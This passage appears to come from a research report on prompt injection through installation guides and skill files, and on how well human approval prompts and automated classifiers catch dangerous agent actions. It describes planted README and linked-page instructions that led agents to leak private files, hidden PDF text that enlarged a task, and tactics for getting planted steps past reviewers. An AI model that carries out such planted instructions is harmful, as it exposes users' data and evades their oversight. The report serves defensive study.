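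Jia and colleagues recommend something similar to a lockfile, the record that package managers keep of exactly which versions they installed. A skill's developer would record the version, source and path of everything the skill uses. Most skills are not ready for this. Only 20% declare their own version, and 59% share a name with at least one other skill, so a name alone is not enough to identify which skill to record. More than 30% of skills have dependencies, but only 1.4% have fields that could list them. Other skills with dependencies mention them in ordinary prose or in scripts, where software has to find them. The researchers' tool recovered 98% of the dependencies that people had marked in a sample of 500 skills.

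A documented supply-chain attack targeted Axios, a popular package for sending web requests. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended on Axios, 98% of them only indirectly, through other packages. They traced the exposure to installation instructions that didn't specify a version, so an agent would install whichever version it received.

Some content cannot be pinned. An error message does not exist until a program produces it, and an online service can change its answers without changing its address. 22% of the skills relied directly on such a service. For an ordinary linked page, the project's developers can review the page, copy it into the project and link to the copy. The project's own hash can then cover the file the agent reads, but the developers have to update the copy themselves when the original changes.

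## How often agents carry out instructions planted in guides

Pinning a guide does not help if the guide was harmful from the start. The outcome then depends first on whether the agent carries out the planted step, ignores it or refuses. In the most detailed test on installation guides, an agent running on an older model sent private files to an outside server in up to 85% of runs. The best models of late 2026 resist injected text much better, failing in about 2% to 10% of cases on one difficult benchmark. But much of the newer evidence comes from tasks where the agent needs only information from a document, rather than instructions to follow, and an attacker who keeps revising the text can succeed more often than the average rate suggests.

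### ReadSecBench

Kao and colleagues built a test set called ReadSecBench from 500 README files, each from a different GitHub project. The projects were split equally among Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, and each had at least ten stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. One researcher inserted an instruction into the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked whether it was plausible for that project. The three mostly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

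The planted instructions varied in wording, in the number of links between the README and the harmful text, and in the kind of action requested. The actions were system commands, uses of ordinary applications, or communication such as email. For most experiments, the researchers ran the test three times, each time on 200 files drawn at random from the 500, and averaged the results.

The agent was Claude Computer Use, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with access to the screen, files, a terminal and the network. An attack succeeded only if private data reached an outside server run by the researchers. Under this strict definition, an attack failed if the agent ignored or refused the instruction, or if it uploaded a placeholder or a harmless file, even when it was trying to comply.

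Direct commands succeeded most often, at a rate of about 84% according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Instructions presented as a team's convention or a default policy succeeded less often, and those phrased as suggestions succeeded least. According to its logs, the agent tended to skip steps that sounded optional. It may have skipped some of them because it could finish the setup without them, rather than out of caution.

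Little else about the README affected the rate, which was similar across programming languages and for instructions at different positions in the file. The rate also stayed high when the planted text was a small part of the document, so an attacker does not need to rewrite a guide to exploit it.

These rates come from a model that is now old, and only testing a current agent on the same READMEs would show how much of the 85% remains.

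### Instructions behind links

At each depth, from the README itself to a page five links away, Kao and colleagues tried seven objectives, including uploading a file and deleting one to remove traces of a leak, with seven trials for each combination. Adding up those trials gives the following totals:

| Links from the README | System and application actions that succeeded | Communication actions that succeeded |
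|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 of 35 | 3 of 14 |
| 1 | 33 of 35 | 4 of 14 |
| 2 | 34 of 35 | 2 of 14 |
| 3 | 25 of 35 | 2 of 14 |
| 4 | 21 of 35 | 2 of 14 |
| 5 | 17 of 35 | 4 of 14 |

For system and application actions, the attacks worked slightly better when the instructions were one or two links away from the README than when they were in it, and mostly worse beyond that. With seven trials, a change in a single objective from 86% to 100% is one extra success, and even the combined rise from 29 to 34 successes could be chance. The later fall from 34 to 17 is unlikely to be chance. The larger samples support the early rise, with Help Net Security reporting a success rate of about 91% at two links, above the "up to 85%" that Kao and colleagues give as their main result.

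They interpret the pattern as agents becoming less cautious after one or two links and more suspicious after a longer chain. The decline may have a simpler explanation, which is that some agents stop following links before they reach the harmful text. The success rate does not distinguish these cases from refusals.

Kao and colleagues suggest limiting agents to one level of links, which they expect would substantially reduce the attack surface. This is doubtful because system and application actions succeeded in 33 of their 35 trials at one link, so an attacker could stay within the limit and still usually succeed. The limit would help somewhat when a guide's trustworthy links eventually lead to a page that someone else controls, as in the chains described earlier.

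### Attempted leaks in a simulation

Kao and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as four model families. In 150 trials each, the models complied with planted instructions 46% to 79% of the time. These figures measure a different event from the 85%, so they aren't directly comparable.

In the simulation, each model had a set of ready-made functions, including some that would have leaked private data on a real computer. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model called one of these. The simulation therefore measured how often a model tried to comply, rather than how often a leak actually occurred, as in the main test.

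The difference could raise or lower the rate. A model that calls a function in a simulation might fail on a real computer because it cannot find the file or reach the network. But a ready-made function makes the leak one easy step, while the agent in the main test had to carry out the transfer itself. Kao and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

Kao and colleagues also tried four complete agents, and all four attempted to execute the planted instructions. Only Claude Computer Use completed the leak. An open-source agent called OpenDevin found the right file and issued a transfer command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That is a fair description of the model, which did what the attacker wanted, but the sandbox was a security control that kept the user's file private.

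### How well readers and detectors spotted the instructions

Fifteen people at a European university, most with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three of the altered READMEs. None identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews, they reported nothing abnormal. In 18, they criticized only grammar or unnatural phrasing, and in the remaining three, they vaguely sensed that something might be inappropriate.

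Kao and colleagues asked participants to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal, rather than threats, because asking them to find threats would have made them more alert than usual. The result is therefore good evidence about people who skim a README before giving it to an agent. It does not measure how well a security reviewer would do, or how people respond to an approval prompt, which at least signals that the action might be risky.

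The sample is also small. If 18% of such readers would normally notice the instruction, a group of 15 would all miss it about one time in twenty. The true detection rate could be well above zero but is unlikely to be high.

Kao and colleagues then tested automated detectors on clean READMEs, READMEs with a planted instruction, and READMEs that linked to one. Six language models judged whether each file was safe. The researchers also ran 12 scanners from the LLM Guard package, which look for features such as code, secrets or forbidden words. The table gives the share of files that some of these detectors flagged as unsafe.

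| Detector | Clean files | Instruction in the README | Instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Guard's code scanner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The code scanner is useless for installation guides, since almost all of them contain commands. The prompt injection scanner flagged clean and altered files equally often, so its warnings did not help identify the altered ones.

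Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable without unacceptable false alarms, which seems too pessimistic for instructions in the README itself. GPT-4o and o3 flagged nine tenths of the altered files and none of the clean ones, with a prompt that asked only whether the file was safe and why. The researchers acknowledge that a more careful prompt or a specially trained classifier might do better, though they expect it would also flag more legitimate guides.

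Detection failed most clearly when the planted instruction was on a linked page, with GPT-4o's detection rate falling from 0.9 to 0.3. A detector that receives only the README can judge only the link, and an ordinary-looking link is little evidence of an attack. Checking each page when the agent opens it would address this but require many more checks.

Newer models were also not always better at detection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged far fewer altered files than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also ran the agent in the main test, so if the same model had inspected the guide first, it would have caught only about three in ten of the planted instructions.

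### Newer models

Developers reported substantial improvements during 2026. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The September edition of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's tests, described the model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covered.

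GPT-5.6 rarely failed when prompt-injection attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An installation guide normally reaches an agent through tools or as outside content.

PromptArmor, a security company rather than a model developer, compared models in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark whose leaderboard includes models released in November 2026. It took realistic office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data, running ransomware and manipulating systems. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models, but the rate varied greatly between models.

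| Developer | Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra supports OpenAI's statement. But newer models were not always safer. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3. The difference between the two Gemini models is within the margin of error.

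PromptArmor has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, and it advertises the benchmark's high success rates against leading models as an advantage. The benchmark's rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an average attack works. They can't be compared with ReadSecBench's 85% to measure progress, because the tasks, attacks and goals are different.

### Planted steps that fit the task

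An injection is easiest to recognize when it has nothing to do with the work. In one run of *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that plants instructions in several kinds of content, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing API documentation. A file of sample requests contained a planted instruction to enable remote access to the machine. The model identified the instruction as social engineering in its reasoning and carried on with the documentation.

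Another run in *INFUSE* used a defense that depends on keeping the user's task separate from the text the agent reads. The runtime put the task in brackets, told the agent to follow only the bracketed instruction, and repeated the reminder after each output. The agent ignored the injected text and continued measuring disk usage. But if the task had been to follow an installation guide, the reminder would not have specified which of the guide's steps to accept.

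*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* contains tasks much closer to that situation. In several, the user asks the agent to follow a project's README to install dependencies, start a server or run a first round of data processing. Skill files pose the same problem, because an agent opens a skill in order to follow it. A low failure rate on emails or web pages is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle a malicious skill or guide correctly.

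A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates how agents can resist obvious injections and still accept extra work. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked Claude and Codex for a complete worked answer sheet to an algebra quiz. The printed quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained text that software could extract but readers could not see, including a sixth problem, a request for the assistant to identify its model, and a request involving a cryptographic signature.

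Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither added a sixth problem when given the unaltered quiz. Neither complied with the signing request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was not on the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved the problem even though it wrote on its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as document content, not as instructions.

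Howard recorded only one run for each assistant with each version, so the experiment can't provide a failure rate. Solving the extra problem was also defensible, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed what they had done. But the hidden text still enlarged the task, and it succeeded where the odder requests failed because it looked like more of the same work. An extra algebra problem is harmless, but the equivalent in an installation guide would be an unnecessary package in a list, which can run code.

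When a planted step looks like part of the user's own request, whether the agent carries it out also depends on how readily the model refuses harmful requests in general. In tests without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared, although it also helped most often with legitimate security work. A model can therefore get better at ignoring injected text without getting better at refusing harmful requests that appear to come from the user.

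### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks written in advance. Its success rate, the share of those attacks that worked, is a good guide to what would happen if someone copied them. Fixed sets also help compare two versions of a model. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. Failures therefore rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%, which OpenAI might not have noticed without a fixed test.

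An adaptive attacker observes what fails, changes the attack, and needs only one text that works, so the average success rate over many texts can be very misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million injection attempts against agents running on 22 models. They produced more than 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts. The successful attacks often worked on other agents too. The organizers then built a benchmark from the collected attacks, and those attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

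In a later competition, newer models were harder to attack, though none was immune. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants were apparently not running out of ideas.

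It might seem possible to calculate the effect of persistence from the success rate of one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 86% after ten attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

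The formula fails because attempts are not independent. Some targets are compromised quickly, while others resist nearly everything the attacker tries. Persistence therefore helped the attacker greatly, but less than the single-attempt rate would imply. The only reliable way to learn how much it helps is to test with a stated number of attempts and an attacker who can respond to failures.

Results against adaptive attackers have also improved. According to Digital Applied (2026), in Anthropic's tests of coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. If these are shares of individual attempts, 200 attempts against Fable 5 would still produce an average of 0.8 successes per scenario. Safeguards outside the model can reduce the rate further. In the browser tests VentureBeat describes, attacks succeeded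 at least 5.9% of the time against every model without these safeguards, but the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5% when Anthropic turned them on.

Even an adaptive test is limited by the attacker's skill. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes testing by human experts as the most trusted method but too slow to use at scale, and automated sets of attacks as poor at adapting. Its benchmark consists of the best attacks from an online game in which players adapted their attacks to particular situations. This gives developers much stronger attacks than they might write themselves. But a fixed collection becomes less useful over time, because developers can train against it and attackers can switch to new methods.

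Unlike the attacker in most of these tests, someone who writes a malicious guide can also try many versions privately on the same agent the victims use and publish only the one that works best. Each victim's agent then faces one attempt selected from many. A version that worked in private may fail later, because the developer may detect the private tests or change the agent's safeguards before the guide spreads. But the attacker does not need a high success rate. If a guide worked on 1% of the 10,000 agents that followed it, it would compromise about 100.

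## How well people review repeated approval prompts

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to refuse a planted step when an agent tries to carry it out. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's first report on its automated reviewer, Anthropic said that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic put the figure at 97% and described a controlled test in which people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Approval fatigue is probably part of the reason, but studies of other warnings suggest that people also miss dangers because a prompt gives them too little information to judge the risk.

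### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of proposed actions are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random, without reading any of them, would on average stop about one dangerous action and 29 safe ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of the actions, but the random one lets nearly every dangerous action through. To tell them apart, we would need to know which actions were dangerous.

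Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or that the models became better at proposing actions users want.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, a permission nearly as broad because an interpreter can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

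*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, found that auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. According to the paper, users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how often auto-approval leads to harm, because people don't report sessions where nothing goes wrong.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they clearly read some dialogs. But the two rates measure different judgments. A user can reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they prefer another approach, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Even a careful reviewer would probably reject more plans than commands.

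### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

A study of how well people catch dangerous actions has to show them some dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was measuring.

Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier model that reviews actions in auto mode.

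The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
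| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human check on top of the classifier would have added very little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they could be overrepresented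 in the late group.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about code. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of its post but developers in a chart caption. This matters because developers should find it easier to recognize a destructive command. Willison (2026) quotes the caption in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's post.

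The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be on their own computers, where they have something to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of browser warnings, cites a laboratory experiment in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. On the other hand, people could do even worse at catching a planted step in an installation guide, which may look ordinary, than they did with Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands.

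Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. This matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Fewer interruptions also make the product more useful. In the same post, Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. But the outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the study's weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

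Willison is convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious but innocent-looking helper before testing the code. A person who saw only the helper's name in an approval prompt would also have little reason to refuse it.

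Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users did have their own projects at stake, but they had chosen their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work. Flagged sessions also can't be used to estimate how common harm is in either mode overall.

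Both comparisons are with typical users rather than careful ones. In its first report, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Several chances to catch an attack

An attack may need more than one dangerous step, and each step that triggers a prompt gives the user another chance to notice. If the user catches each step with probability p, and the decisions are independent, the chance of catching at least one of three steps is

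1 − (1 − p)³.

With the testers' average of p = 0.136, the chance of catching the attack at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.864³, or about 36%, so a typical tester would usually miss it all three times. With the 5% rate that Anthropic found late in a session, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

As with an attacker's repeated attempts, independence is doubtful because people differ in how closely they read prompts, so the formula probably overestimates how much repetition helps. Suppose 13.6% of users read every prompt closely and the rest read none. The average is the same as before, but the chance that a user catches at least one of the three steps is still only 13.6%, because users who miss the first step also miss the others. Real users presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

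One strange request may make a user suspicious enough to read the next one carefully or check what the agent has already done. An attacker would therefore want the first steps to look ordinary.

The calculation also assumes that refusing one step stops the attack. That is reasonable if the attacker needs all three steps, although the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. If any one step could do the damage alone, the user has to catch all three, and the probability of that is 0.136³, or about 0.25%, if the decisions are independent.

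### Warnings that people heeded

People do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013 to users who shared their usage data. Some warned of malware and others of phishing, where a site tries to trick visitors into giving away information such as passwords. The remainder were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. This table shows how often users clicked through to the site anyway:

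| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

During ordinary browsing, most users heeded five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings had several advantages over an agent's approval prompt, since they were almost always correct, filled the whole page, and advised against continuing. A user who obeyed one often lost only a visit to a website. An approval prompt usually concerns a safe action, and refusing it holds up work the user asked for.

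SSL warnings are a closer comparison to approval prompts because many of them come from badly configured servers rather than attacks. People clicked through SSL warnings more often in both browsers.

Firefox's SSL warning had a picture of a policeman, and its title included the word "untrusted". Akhawe and Felt think these differences contributed to the 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings, but they doubt that appearance was the main cause. Chrome did not let users bypass its warning at all on some important sites, which could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

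Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times. That person would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Approval rates for agents can mislead in the same way. If users write rules that exempt the commands they always approve, the approval rate for the remaining prompts will fall, even if nobody has become more careful.

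Requiring more clicks to dismiss a browser warning did not reliably stop people from dismissing it. Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks to bypass an SSL warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through whatever follows.

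Better design can still get more people to heed warnings. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. They credited recent design changes with improving adherence, but noted earlier evidence that many people still did not understand the warnings.

Permission screens on early Android phones did much worse. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, so closer attention alone would not have been enough. These screens resembled agents' approval prompts more than malware warnings did, because they were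 a routine part of installing an app rather than a sign that something was wrong.

### The effect of repetition

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. Over three weeks, people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), people heeded warnings 20 percent more of the time when the warnings' appearance changed slightly.

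A new color or layout adds no information about the risk, so the improvement suggests that people had partly stopped noticing the familiar warning, rather than deciding each time that the danger was not real.

This loss of attention can spread from harmless messages to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who have grown used to routine notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making security warnings look different, or requiring a different response to them, reduced the effect. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous prompt differed from the routine ones only in its text, so this carryover would have been likely among the testers.

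Akhawe and Felt found signs of the same problem in Chrome. Certificates from issuers the browser did not trust caused 56% of SSL warnings. Users clicked through 81.8% of these, compared with 57.4% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also decided faster when the warning was about an untrusted issuer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but say it could also be because a site with an untrusted certificate produces the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work.

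In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that cutting the number of prompts did not improve people's decisions, which suggests that frequency is not the only problem. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

| How the assistant asked for permission | Average number of prompts | Prompts for excessive actions that users approved |
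|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules decided when to ask | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The third group blocked less overreach overall than the group that reviewed everything. Most people in the third group had set nearly all their rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

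Yan's sessions were too short to rule out fatigue. Participants took about 11 minutes on average to complete the study, and none came close to the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But the results show that fewer prompts do not automatically improve people's answers.

People may also check less because the agent keeps succeeding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described becoming "mindless" after seeing the system do a good job. The researchers then asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. They often missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet remained confident in their judgment.

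This could be a serious problem with installation guides. If the first ten steps work and the eleventh is malicious, the user has reason to trust the eleventh because the earlier ones worked. A malicious step can also succeed without any visible failure, so the user sees no sign that they should check it again.

### Missing information

Even an attentive user can approve a dangerous action if the prompt does not show what the action would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that displayed commands but not their effects on the user's files.

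*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much additional information helps users review approval prompts. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can recognize the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

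The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
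| The same information, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Everyone faced the same small number of decisions, so fatigue can't explain the differences between versions. Most of the improvement came from adding information. After adjustment, organizing that information was associated with a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per version, the study was too small to tell whether organizing the information helped further.

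With the best version, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. When a violation depended on connections across several steps, the best version did no better than the plain log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. This suggests that reviewers may also miss attacks that use instruction chains.

Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but two differences may help explain the gap. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, and on average half of those requests were malicious. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding session and saw only one malicious request. People who expect most requests to be safe may need a much stronger signal before they stop and read.

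Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that was secretly working for an attacker. People who saw a single notice at the start spotted something unusual in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious. *Are You Sure?* gives two different sets of group sizes for these conditions, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain.

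The interrupting alert worked best where people could easily check the result. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email, where checking took more effort. But people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Among those who reviewed every action, 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. They distinguished between consequences that they understood, even if they often allowed actions that nobody had asked for.

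### The case for approval prompts

In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that would have run without review. Yan's participants did better. When they reviewed every action, they blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

Users also have information that an automated reviewer lacks, such as which files they can do without and whether "clean up the old branches" was meant to include the copies on a shared server. In its first report, Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user is the best person to judge whether they consent, provided that the prompt makes clear what they are consenting to.

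Approval prompts also keep the decision with the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that gave users little insight or control. Users who find the prompts tiresome may still prefer them to automated decisions they can't inspect.

If the runtime saves the answers, the record of what the agent proposed and what the user allowed can help an investigator find when an installation went wrong. But the record proves only that someone clicked a button, so a company that treats it as proof of informed consent could blame the user for a danger that the prompt did not reveal.

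Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced users, according to Anthropic's figures in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Many of these interruptions may be to correct ordinary mistakes, so they are weak evidence that experienced users would catch an attack. An interruption can also come too late if the agent has already sent a private file elsewhere.

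Approval prompts are most likely to work when they are rare and a large share of them should be refused. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. If the user has to review every action and spends 33 seconds on each, about the median for Hossain and colleagues' best version, the review takes more than nine hours. If the runtime prompts the user only for the ten riskiest actions, and the dangerous one is among them, the review takes five and a half minutes.

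How well people would do under those conditions is uncertain. One dangerous request in ten is a much lower rate than the one in two that Hossain and colleagues used, but much higher than the rate Anthropic's testers faced, especially those who had already answered 50 prompts.

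## What an approval covers and when it stops being valid

An approval protects a user only if the software applies it to the action they had in mind, even if they read the prompt carefully. For example, permission to install one package should not let the agent install a different one later. But many coding agents store approvals with so little detail that an approval can cover later actions the user never considered.

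### The parts of an approval

An approval is one person's decision to allow an action under certain conditions. If an agent following an installation guide asks to install a package, the conditions might be these:

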